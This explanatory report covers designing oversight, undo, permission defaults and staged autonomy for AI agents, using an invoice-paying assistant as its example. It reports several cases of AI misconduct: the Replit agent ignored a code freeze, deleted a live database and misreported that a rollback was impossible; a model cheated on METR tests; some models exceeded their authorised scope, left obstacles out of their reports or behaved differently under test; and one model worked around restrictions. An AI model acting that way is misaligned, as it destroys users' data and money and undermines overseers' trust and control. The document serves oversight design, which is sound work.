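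- the bills still to pay, with any unfinished drafts
- the assumptions the assistant has made so far
- scheduled actions that will still happen while the assistant is paused
- what the assistant will do first when it resumes.

Scheduled actions are easy to forget. If the assistant has scheduled ten payments for midnight and the bookkeeper pauses the assistant at six, she will probably assume the pause covers them. The product should either hold the payments or warn her that they will still go out.

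Magentic-UI saves its agents' internal state so that a session can resume later. It also gives the user the agent's browser, open at the same page, and reminds her to tell the agent about any changes she makes. She may well forget, and if she pays three bills during a pause, an assistant that resumes from its saved state will still have them on its list. It should therefore reread the accounts before it continues. A user who has lost the skill to do the work will get little use from even a complete record.

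### Inspecting the result

When the agent has finished, the user has to decide whether to accept the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarizing a completed run by asking 12 people to judge whether the agent's answers to factual questions were correct. The first summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, the second was a written answer with links to evidence, and the third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

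When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the other two. Each design came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants' explanations show that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is easy to do when every step is sensible and one number is wrong.

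The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Compared with the original display, participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but hardly more accurately. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a tidy checklist can make a wrong answer look verified.

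A product can reduce this risk by restricting when a requirement is ticked. In the earlier comparison, the researchers ticked a requirement if the agent's record showed it as complete, even when it wasn't. An invoice assistant could instead tick "account number matches earlier bills" only after ordinary software has compared the numbers and confirmed that they match, and leave the box empty if there are no earlier bills.

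### Ways to undo

People miss errors even when they inspect the result, so a product also needs ways to cancel or reverse actions. The main methods protect different things.

| Method | How it works | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent prepares an action and a separate step releases it | A payment waiting for release | The user may release it without reading |
| Delayed sending | The action waits for a fixed time, during which the user can cancel it | Payments that leave at 5 p.m. | It goes ahead if nobody looks |
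| Version history | The software keeps earlier versions of each record | Restoring a supplier's old address | Others may already have used the wrong version |
| Checkpoint | The software saves everything at one moment and can return to it | The accounts as they were before a month-end run | Going back also removes good work done since |
| Separate test environment | The agent works on a copy with no connection to the live system | Trying a new matching rule on last month's bills | The copy may differ from the live system |

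Delaying payments so the bookkeeper can review them together can cost much less than asking her about each one. Suppose her 25 daily payments go out at 5 p.m. and she spends five minutes reviewing them beforehand. At $60 an hour, the review costs $5. If 1% of payments are wrong and each error costs $500, the day's errors cost $125 on average, so the review is worthwhile if she catches at least 4% of the errors. Answering a half-minute question about each payment would cost $12.50, so she would need to catch at least 10%. The assistant should still hold unusual payments until she answers, in case she misses a review.

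Checkpoints and version history suit different mistakes. If the assistant puts 40 bills in the wrong category on Monday and the bookkeeper enters 60 correct ones on Tuesday, going back to Monday morning's checkpoint would also erase Tuesday's work. Version history lets her restore only the 40, but restoring them one at a time is tedious. If the software records which run made each change, she can undo Monday's whole run at once.

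All of these methods also have to be out of the agent's reach. A backup is little protection if the agent can delete it with the same password it uses for the live records. A checkpoint that covers only the project's files won't restore a database that the agent changed with a command. Organisations should also practise restoring their data, since an untested backup may fail in an emergency.

Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible, to identify those that undo can't cover. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it, while scrolling never is and needs no approval. Clicking a button might be irreversible, because it could open a menu or place an order, so a separate AI model decides whether to ask the user. Agents do most things on the web by clicking, so many of their actions need this judgment.

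None of the methods in the table can make a recipient forget a client's debts after reading about them in an email, recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn, or undo a missed tax deadline. Other people's reactions are also hard to reverse. If the assistant wrongly tells a drug supplier that the hospital disputes its bill, and the supplier stops deliveries, correcting the record won't restock the ward. These actions need a limit or an approval beforehand.

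### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building and running software online, deleted a customer's live database. The customer was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, who described the incident in public posts as it unfolded. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

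The agent then reported that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, could not recover the data. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding records that he could have restored in minutes. A product should therefore show its restore points directly, in a part of the screen that doesn't depend on what the agent says can be recovered.

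Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent building an app would not work on the database used by the app's customers. It was also working on staging environments, where developers can try a change before releasing it, and on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without altering code. Masad pointed out that users could already restore a whole project from a backup with one click.

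Lemkin's freeze failed because it was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had access to make changes. A mode that removes that access would enforce the same freeze in software. Separate databases limit the damage from mistakes during development, but developers still have to move finished changes to the live system, and that step needs its own backup and check. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of what went wrong, since language models can produce plausible explanations that don't match how they reached a decision.

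Most of Replit's remedy would work for the bookkeeper's records. She could let the assistant practise on a copy of the accounts that isn't connected to the bank, and keep backups that it can't touch. But once it starts paying real suppliers, restoring the accounts from a backup won't reverse the payments. To protect the money, she has to rely on the payee list, the spending cap and the hours before the payments leave.

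## Defaults and the limits organisations set

The payee list and the spending cap protect the bookkeeper's clients only if neither the assistant nor a user in a hurry can change them. In a larger organisation, an administrator usually sets such limits, and the vendor has already set others.

### Who can overrule whom

A deployed product has four layers of authority. The vendor forbids some actions for every customer. An administrator sets limits for one organisation, a user chooses preferences within those limits, and an instruction can override those preferences for a single task.

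Suppose the invoice assistant's vendor lets it pay at most $50,000 without approval, the hospital's administrator allows $1,000, and a clerk prefers $500. The most it may pay alone is

min(*V*, *A*, *U*)

where *V* is the vendor's limit, *A* is the administrator's, and *U* is the clerk's latest word, whether a standing preference or an instruction for today. Normally that is $500. If she tells the assistant to go up to $800 for this run, it is $800, since she is only replacing her own preference. If she says $5,000, the assistant stops at $1,000.

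When several limits apply, the strictest one takes effect, but when several starting values apply, the most specific one does. An administrator who confuses limits with starting values may set a cautious starting value and assume that nobody can change it.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how an administrator can override developers' own Claude Code settings by sending managed settings to every developer's machine. The sample policy stops the agent from reading certain secret files, turns off the mode that bypasses permission checks, and disables any permission rules the developers have written. For a few settings, a developer's stricter choice still applies, so she can switch off a feature that the administrator allows.

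Users can change the permission mode after a session starts. According to Anthropic, an option typed when launching Claude Code overrides the starting mode in a settings file, which overrides the built-in default. If the hospital's administrator only sets manual approval as the default, a developer can still switch to auto mode with a few keystrokes. To prevent that, the administrator must disable auto mode with a separate setting. A rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, even the one that bypasses checks.

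Users can override some vendor prohibitions that sound fixed. In every mode, Claude Code does not automatically approve certain actions, such as deleting a user's whole home folder, but a user who bypasses permission checks can turn off the prompt for that deletion too.

Layers of settings can also combine in unintended ways. A project's shared settings file can't switch a session to auto mode, which stops whoever wrote the file from loosening other people's checks. But if the file specifies auto mode, Claude Code uses the built-in default instead of the developer's personal setting. The built-in default is now usually auto mode, so a developer who had chosen manual approval could end up in auto mode.

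Administrators can make a similar mistake. Suppose the hospital's IT department sends out a central policy that only sets which model to use, while the security team has put a file on each machine that stops the agent from reading patient exports. By default, Claude Code applies the central policy and ignores the file without a warning. A newer setting combines the two, and a status command shows which source is being applied.

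### Requirements and defaults in Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which apply when Codex starts. Users can change the defaults during a session, but Codex restores them at the next launch.

If the hospital's requirements allow only the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes and a developer asks for full access, Codex falls back to one of the permitted sandboxes and tells her. If workspace-write were only a managed default, she could switch to full access for the rest of the session. Administrators can also set required rules that make Codex ask before running a command or that forbid the command, but they can't use these rules to allow one. When rules conflict, the strictest applies.

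Someone who belongs to several groups gets only the first matching group policy. If the policy for contractors restricts the sandbox and the policy for finance systems requires approvals, a contractor working on finance systems gets only the sandbox restriction or only the approvals, depending on which policy comes first.

Codex also fetches requirements from OpenAI's servers on a "best-effort basis", so it starts without them if it can't reach the service and has no valid saved copy. An administrator can guard against this by keeping the same requirements in a file on each machine. An invoice assistant should instead stop making payments whenever it can't load the hospital's limits, though it can keep drafting.

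### What organisations keep for people

OpenAI uses both kinds of setting for its own staff. OpenAI (2026) requires their Codex agents to stay inside the sandbox and to search a stored copy of the web. The agents can connect to known addresses without approval but need it for unfamiliar ones, and a public text-sharing site is blocked. Another AI agent investigates security alerts using logs of what users asked for and which actions ran, then passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI does not report how many incidents these controls prevented.

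Anthropic describes three customers that run Claude Code in auto mode every day. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer had already built a similar system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person over Slack. He now uses auto mode for all his own code, including research agents that work overnight. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back to manual approval and checks each review before it goes out.

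An engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each tool call himself. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager configured his auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, and none of them describes a serious failure, so their accounts provide little evidence of how auto mode works at a typical company. The exceptions they made are more informative, because they kept a person involved in messages to others and changes to live systems, much as the action table for the invoice assistant would suggest. But two of the three rely on an engineer remembering to change modes, which is a weak safeguard in a department where several clerks share one assistant.

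### A policy for the hospital

The hospital could write its policy for the invoice assistant like this.

| Action | The hospital's limit | What a clerk may change |
|---|---|---|
| Read, file and match invoices | Runs without approval, in the invoice mailbox only | May ask for more reports |
| Pay up to $1,000 to a known account, matching an order | Ordinary software checks the match and releases the payment at 5 p.m. | May lower the amount or hold a payment |
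| Make any other payment up to $10,000 | One clerk approves | Nothing |
| Pay more than $10,000, or take the week's payments to one supplier past $10,000 without a manager's review | A clerk approves, then a finance manager | Nothing |
| Pay to new or changed bank details | A clerk first phones the supplier on the number already on file, whatever the amount | Nothing |
| Change the limits, the payee list or its own permissions | Barred to the assistant | Nothing |

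The assistant prepares payments but never releases them, which preserves the hospital's rule that whoever enters a payment may not release it. The weekly total stops anyone from splitting a large payment into small ones.

The asking rule can help set the payment size above which a second approver is required. Suppose 1% of large payments are wrong and the clerk catches 45% of those, the rate for a conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If the manager then catches 45% of the remaining 0.55%, her check saves an average of 0.0055 × 0.45, or about 0.25%, of the loss from a wrong payment. Five minutes of her time costs $5 at the $60 an hour used earlier, so the check is worthwhile when that loss exceeds about $2,000. If the hospital usually recovers four-fifths of a large wrong payment, the check is worthwhile for payments over about $10,000.

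This calculation assumes that the manager checks as carefully as she would if the clerk had not checked first. If the clerk's approval makes her less careful and she catches only 5% of the remaining errors, the threshold rises to about $91,000. The hospital should therefore give her a different check from the clerk's, such as confirming with the ward that the goods arrived.

The hospital should enforce the rule at the bank, which can refuse to release a large payment without two people's authorisation. If a clerk types "the manager has agreed, pay the $14,000 today", the assistant can prepare the payment, but the bank still waits for the manager's authorisation. An automated reviewer can't stand in for either person. Similarly, when an organisation requires approval for a connected tool, Claude Code sends the request straight to the user instead of to an automated reviewer. The hospital's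 policy should also name a deputy, because staff who can't reach the manager will be tempted to use her password.

### Why the default matters so much

Most users never open a product's settings. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, the developer Vonk (2026) wrote in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that he had already been using it by choice, but "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

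The best-known evidence for this effect comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose with no default, 79% chose to donate. The last figure suggests that many people in the opt-in group would have agreed if they had been asked to choose without a default.

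Defaults may have less effect in software than in donor decisions, because a user may see a permission mode every day and can change it quickly. Still, Claude Code's old default made it hard to tell how much new users trusted the agent, and for the same reason, high use of auto mode under the new default won't show that people trust it.

The default matters more for a sole trader than for a hospital, because the hospital has an administrator who reads release notes, while the sole trader may not know that she can change what the assistant does alone. A product could ask her to choose during setup, but she would then have to judge an assistant she hasn't used. A safer design would have the assistant only write drafts at first, and ask her to choose after she had seen a few weeks of correct ones.

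### The change of August 2026

Anthropic described Claude Code's original default as "purposefully conservative" when it previewed auto mode in March 2026. It opened auto mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July. Auto mode became the default for many of them on 14 August (Hall, 2026, *PSA*).

| Group | What happened from 14 August |
|---|---|
| People on individual and Team plans who had set no default | New sessions started in auto mode, with a notice |
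| People on those plans who had set a different default | They kept it, though Claude Code might ask once whether they wanted to switch |
| Teams whose administrator had set a default | Nothing changed |
| Enterprise customers, and those using the API or a cloud provider | Auto mode stayed optional |

Anthropic said the delay for enterprise customers would give administrators time to review the change. This is a good reason, because a company may have promised its auditors or clients that a person approves certain actions, and a new default could suddenly put it in breach of that promise. The delay also spared these customers an immediate extra cost, since the reviewer's work counted towards their usage charges. Anthropic had stopped charging for it on individual and Team plans and planned to stop charging its other customers too.

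On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations switched. The change extends the default to people who don't write code and are less likely to know what a permission mode is.

By November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the built-in default for Claude Code from version 2.1.283, on every plan and provider. This default applies to sessions that a person runs in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can still choose manual approval, and administrators can disable auto mode. Anthropic can also turn it off remotely, in which case sessions start with manual approval.

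There are two notable exceptions. In recent versions, automated runs that don't set a permission mode start in manual mode. Since nobody is there to answer, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program approves it. Sessions also start in manual mode at organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Developers there can still switch to auto mode, so a hospital that wants to prevent this has to disable auto mode.

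That autumn, Anthropic phased in another default in the same way. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) reports that the merged version of Claude chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was off at first for existing enterprise customers and due to turn on by default on 16 November. Such a delay protects a customer only if someone there uses the time to prepare. A hospital could keep a list of its vendors' planned changes and make one person responsible for each.

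### Who gains from a bolder default

Vendors profit when agents do more. Customers who pay by usage pay more if an agent works longer between interruptions. On a flat subscription, longer runs raise the vendor's computing costs, but they make the product more useful and may persuade customers to buy a bigger plan. This is a reason to examine the vendor's evidence for the new default closely, though it doesn't make the default wrong.

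Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise adopters, people using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, or proposed code changes. It doesn't explain how it made the comparison. Keen users of a new feature often already produce more, so it's quite possible that these people submitted just as many pull requests before they turned auto mode on, in which case the feature added nothing.

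The staged rollout offered a better test. Team plans got the new default in August and Enterprise plans got it later, so Anthropic could compare how much each group's output changed in the weeks between. It would still have to count the code changes that developers rejected or later reversed, because the number of pull requests measures how much work was submitted, not whether it was useful. Similarly, an invoice assistant whose default let it do more alone would send more payments per hour, whether or not they were correct.

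Anthropic also makes a serious safety argument that cautious defaults drive people to switch checks off. It found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users with their own rules allowing such commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping checks entirely.

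A less strict check that people leave on can easily stop more dangerous actions than permission prompts that some people bypass, even if everyone else reads the prompts. About a quarter of Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If users in the other sessions read the prompts and stopped 60% of dangerous actions, prompts would stop only 45% across all sessions, assuming dangerous actions were equally common in both groups.

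But the new default mostly changed sessions for people who had set no default and were therefore answering prompts. Those who had already made bypassing checks their personal default kept that setting and were at most asked whether to switch. The benefit for them depends on how many accepted, which Anthropic could not yet report because it published its case a week before the change took effect. The new default may do more for future users, who will never have a reason to look for the bypass.

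A sandbox can also reduce prompts. Codex leaves the user as its default reviewer, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, and relies more on its sandbox to keep prompts rare. OpenAI has much the same commercial interest as Anthropic, so that interest alone doesn't explain why their defaults differ.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act limits how far a vendor or customer can reduce human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used to screen job applicants, decide who gets public benefits or rank emergency patients for treatment. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to the hospital's invoice assistant.

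Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
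- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital couldn't comply by choosing a clerk who isn't allowed to overrule the system.

The requirement about automation bias is modest. Awareness of a bias doesn't necessarily reduce it, and a provider might try to comply with a standard warning that people soon stop reading. A stronger interpretation would require evidence that reviewers catch errors. This interpretation has some basis in the text, because the measures must enable "effective" oversight.

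Most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

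### Whether the law should require approval

Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The dispute is over whether lawmakers should require such approval more widely.

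Anthropic opposes that for now. In its February 2026 study of how people use its agents, it argued that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It based this on its finding that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and interrupting it. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, which is close to the general approach of Article 14.

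The data on approval fatigue support Anthropic's objection to requiring approval for everything. A law that made the hospital's clerks approve all 8,000 monthly payments could leave them too tired to notice a forgery. It could also make them formally responsible for errors they had little chance of catching.

The objection is weaker when approval is required only for a few serious actions. Anthropic's evidence comes mostly from software, and being able to interrupt an agent helps little once it has sent a payment. Anthropic would also bear much of the burden of a rule that made agents stop more often.

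There are three main arguments for legally requiring human approval. The first is that users and vendors don't bear all the losses from an AI's mistakes. An employer might let an agent reject job applicants unattended, because most of the harm from a wrong rejection falls on the applicant. A company that keeps a person in the process may also lose business to one that doesn't, whereas a legal minimum would apply to both.

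Approval is also easier to inspect. A regulator can check whether two people approved a payment, but it is much harder to establish whether someone could have intervened effectively at a particular time in the past. Finally, some researchers consider human involvement essential in itself. Anthropic's study cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy.

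Two-person approval is easy to inspect, but that is also its main weakness, because a record of two approvals doesn't show that either person read anything. To address this, lawmakers could require approval only for rare actions that are hard to reverse, and judge it by its results. For the hospital's large payments, an inspector could plant a few forged invoices among the real ones and count how many the two approvers stopped. The bank would be ready to block payment on any forgeries they missed.

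## Raising and lowering autonomy as models change

Planted invoices can test the assistant as well as the people who approve its payments. A firm needs a test like this whenever it wants the assistant to do more alone, and whenever the vendor changes the model. Suppose a builders' merchant pays 50 invoices a day, most for about $500, and a clerk approves each one. Under the asking rule, those approvals stop being worth the clerk's time once fewer than one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, so the owner wants to know whether the assistant is that accurate yet.

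### A trial in three steps

The owner first has to define the task narrowly enough to test. "Paying bills" is too broad, but "paying bills of up to $500 that match an order, from suppliers already in the accounts" is about right. She also has to decide what counts as an error, such as a wrong payee, a wrong amount, a bill paid twice or a disputed bill paid at all. Then she sets the error rate she can tolerate, here one in 1,000, and writes down what would raise or lower the assistant's autonomy. If she leaves that until later, she will be tempted to dismiss the first wrong payment as a one-off.

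| Step | What the assistant does | What moves it up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | Prepares each payment, while the clerk pays the bill as before without seeing the proposal | 3,000 proposals without an error | It stays here until it passes |
| Approval | Sends each payment once the clerk agrees | A month in which every payment goes through correctly | Any payment the clerk did not approve |
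| Within limits | Pays bills of up to $500 to known accounts alone | A new trial with a higher limit | Two errors in a week, one payment to a stranger's account, or a new model or tool |

The first step saves the clerk no time, but it gives the best evidence because she can't be swayed by a proposal she hasn't seen. When her payment and the proposal differ, someone has to find out which was right, since the clerk will sometimes be wrong. The approval step then tests things that proposals can't, such as whether the assistant notices when the bank rejects a payment and whether it sends the same payment twice.

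Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed pilot, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service. They recommend stricter requirements for agents whose output takes effect without review.

The trigger for lowering autonomy should respond quickly when the assistant gets worse, without causing constant false alarms. Suppose the trigger is two errors in a week of 250 payments. If the assistant makes one error in 1,000 payments, this will happen by chance about once in 38 weeks. If it deteriorates to one error in 100, the trigger will fire within two weeks more than nine times out of ten. So the merchant needs three months of evidence to raise the setting but only a week or two to lower it. This is reasonable when a false alarm means a few extra hours of approvals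 and a missed deterioration costs $500 per error.

### What a clean record proves

The 3,000 in the table comes from a short calculation. If each payment has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

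(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean payments, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. She needs about 3,000 clean payments to have the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, which takes 60 working days at 50 payments a day. The bookkeeper, with 25 payments a day, would need 120 working days.

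A good assistant can easily fail this test. One that makes an error every 3,000 payments has a third of the error rate the owner allows, but its chance of completing the trial without an error is 37%. For an assistant that makes one error in 10,000 payments, the chance is still just 74%. The owner could allow a single error if she decides to do so beforehand and extends the trial to about 4,750 payments, or 95 working days. The assistant that makes one error in 10,000 payments would then pass 92% of the time.

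She should not simply restart the count after each error until she gets a clean run, because even an assistant that makes one error in 1,000 payments would eventually pass, after about 19,000 payments on average.

### What breaks the inference

The formula counts only errors that someone noticed. If a checker catches only a share *d* of them, the bound after a clean run rises to about 3/(*n* × *d*). Suppose the owner had skipped the first step and relied on the clerk's approvals. With the 45% catch rate that Hossain and colleagues measured for a conventional prompt, 3,000 clean approvals show only that the error rate is below one in 450. With the 5% rate of Anthropic's tired testers, the bound is one in 50. Some errors also surface late or never. A supplier will complain about a missing payment but may not report a duplicate. The owner should therefore wait for the supplier's next statement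 before she counts a payment as clean.

Errors can also come in groups. If the assistant misreads a supplier's new layout, it may get every bill from that supplier wrong. Suppose the 3,000 bills came from 150 suppliers and the assistant's errors depend entirely on the layout. The trial then amounts to 150 independent tests rather than 3,000, and the bound is 2% of suppliers.

A change in the mix of tasks also makes a track record less useful. When one payment in eleven goes to a new supplier, 3,000 payments include about 270 of that kind, enough to show an error rate below about 1.1% for new suppliers. If the merchant opens a second branch and half its bills come from new suppliers, the old record provides little evidence about them. Success rates can vary widely between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company succeeded on 79% of tasks that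 involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. At those rates, a team that gave an agent four monitoring tasks for every coding task would see 68% of them succeed. If the team reversed the proportions, the same agent would succeed on 36%.

A new tool gives an assistant new ways to fail. If the vendor lets its assistant edit supplier records, the assistant might enter a forger's account number in a supplier's record and then pay the forger, and the payment would pass a check against that record. Earlier trials couldn't have revealed this, because the assistant couldn't edit the records then.

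New models are the most awkward change because they come so often. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a new version of its most advanced model, less than two months after the previous version. If the merchant's vendor released models at that pace, each new model would arrive before the 60-day trial of the last one had ended.

The owner can shorten the retest by saving invoices whose correct payments she already knows. The new model could process all 3,000 overnight with payments switched off. If it disagrees with the old model on 40, the clerk can review those in under half an hour. Reviewing only disagreements misses errors that both models make, but the saved answers should catch these if they are right. The retest also can't cover next month's forgeries or layouts, so the assistant should spend a few weeks at a lower step before returning to its previous one. Some of the earlier evidence still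 holds, such as the record of the ordinary software that compares account numbers, since nobody has changed that software.

### Time horizons and the limits of average success

A new model may well be better on average, as its vendor will usually say, but the merchant's setting depends on how reliably the model completes tasks. In December 2025, METR measured a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the longest it had recorded until then, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the 80% figure was about the same as for older models. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier that year, the 50% horizon had grown almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon had not quite doubled. Someone who lengthened the assistant's unattended tasks in line with the 50% horizon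 would have seen them fail fairly often.

Part of that gap may be noise, because METR had few long test tasks. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends over the years, and the gap looks smaller in newer figures. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its results in May 2026, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours. The 50% horizon is therefore still at least four times as long as the 80% horizon, and a payment product needs a success rate far above 80%.

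Naam estimates much shorter horizons for real work, about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google for an 80% success rate. He raised the OpenAI figure so that ambiguous or impossible requests wouldn't count against the agent. One reason for the difference is that METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist may finish the same work up to ten times faster. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives another reason, taken from METR's own list of limitations. The benchmark tasks seldom make resources scarce, never require dealing with other agents and are rarely punishing when something goes wrong. Paying suppliers is a punishing task in this sense.

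A high score can even come from behaviour that should count against an agent, such as clearing the invoice queue by marking disputed bills as settled. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, meaning exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The test's prompts and setup may have affected the rate, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. Still, anyone using such scores to set autonomy should check how the model got them.

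### Consistency and predictability

Two assistants with the same average accuracy can need different autonomy settings. Suppose each gets 90 of the merchant's 100 regular monthly bills right. The first always fails on the same ten, perhaps because those suppliers send scanned handwriting. After a few months the owner can give those ten to the clerk and let the assistant pay the rest. The second fails on a random ten each month. After five months it will have handled only about 59 bills correctly every time, and those are as likely as the others to go wrong in the sixth.

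This is why Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from accuracy. Each of their tests, adapted here to invoices, would give the owner information about a new model that is missing from its average accuracy.

| Measure | How to test it on the invoice assistant | What Rabanser and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Give it the same bill five times and see whether the result changes | Low for all models, including the newest |
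| Robustness to wording | Ask it to "pay Patel" and then to "settle Patel's bill" | Very different between models, with modest gains in the newest |
| Robustness to faults | Make the accounting software time out | High for most models |
| Calibration | Compare its stated confidence with how often it is right | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Discrimination | See whether it is less confident about the payments it gets wrong | Generally better on customer service, but not on general assistant tasks |

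The merchant's assistant could decide for itself when to ask only if its confidence scores had good discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct payment has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. At 50%, the scores don't help separate the two. If the assistant reports 99% confidence in every payment and is right 99% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but the owner can't use the scores to find the bad payments because every score is the same. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination worsened in some of the most recent models on the general tasks, so a rule that worked with the old model, such as "ask me below 95% confidence", may stop working after an upgrade.

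Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model has more ways to approach the same task.

They leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate condition, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still get a good average. For the merchant, no improvement in reading totals could make up for a new tendency to pay unknown accounts.

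Rabanser and colleagues used a single software setup around the models for each benchmark, so another product might have a quite different profile. Anyone building a private test set should also expect it to contain errors. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' calibration was markedly better on the corrected set, because some of the confident answers previously marked as mistakes were correct. The merchant's saved invoices will contain a few of the clerk's own errors, and the owner should check them before she blames the new model.

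An agent that does well in tests can still fail in use. Rabanser and colleagues mention OpenAI's Operator, a consumer agent that had looked capable in internal tests but made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### A release held back over scope

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users. Neither complaint was about skill; a model can read every invoice correctly and still pay one that the owner asked it only to record.

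The merchant therefore needs separate test cases for scope. These could include bills marked "hold" among the saved invoices, requests to prepare a payment without sending it, and a supplier that only the clerk may pay. An ordinary record of 3,000 payments might contain so few of these cases that an assistant could get them all wrong and still pass.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not improve in every respect. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better professional documents, coding and computer use at lower cost. According to the company's safety document, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra, the last version on general release, on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. However, the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles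 when they reported on their work.

That matters a lot to a user who supervises by reading reports. If the merchant's assistant ran on such a model, it might complete more payments correctly but be less likely to mention that it couldn't find three of the orders. The owner could keep the same payment limit, but she would need to get the list of unmatched bills from the accounting software rather than rely on the assistant's summary.

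OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, artificial tests will overstate how well it behaves in use. The merchant's first step is less exposed to this problem than most tests because the assistant works on real invoices as they arrive, though it might still infer from the disabled payment tool that it is in a trial.

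### A model withdrawn and restored

OpenAI has also lowered the autonomy of a model already in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and gave to staff for limited, monitored use. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they ran into a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it. None of OpenAI's existing tests had caught the behaviour.

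The company paused access, then made four changes before it restored any:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs.
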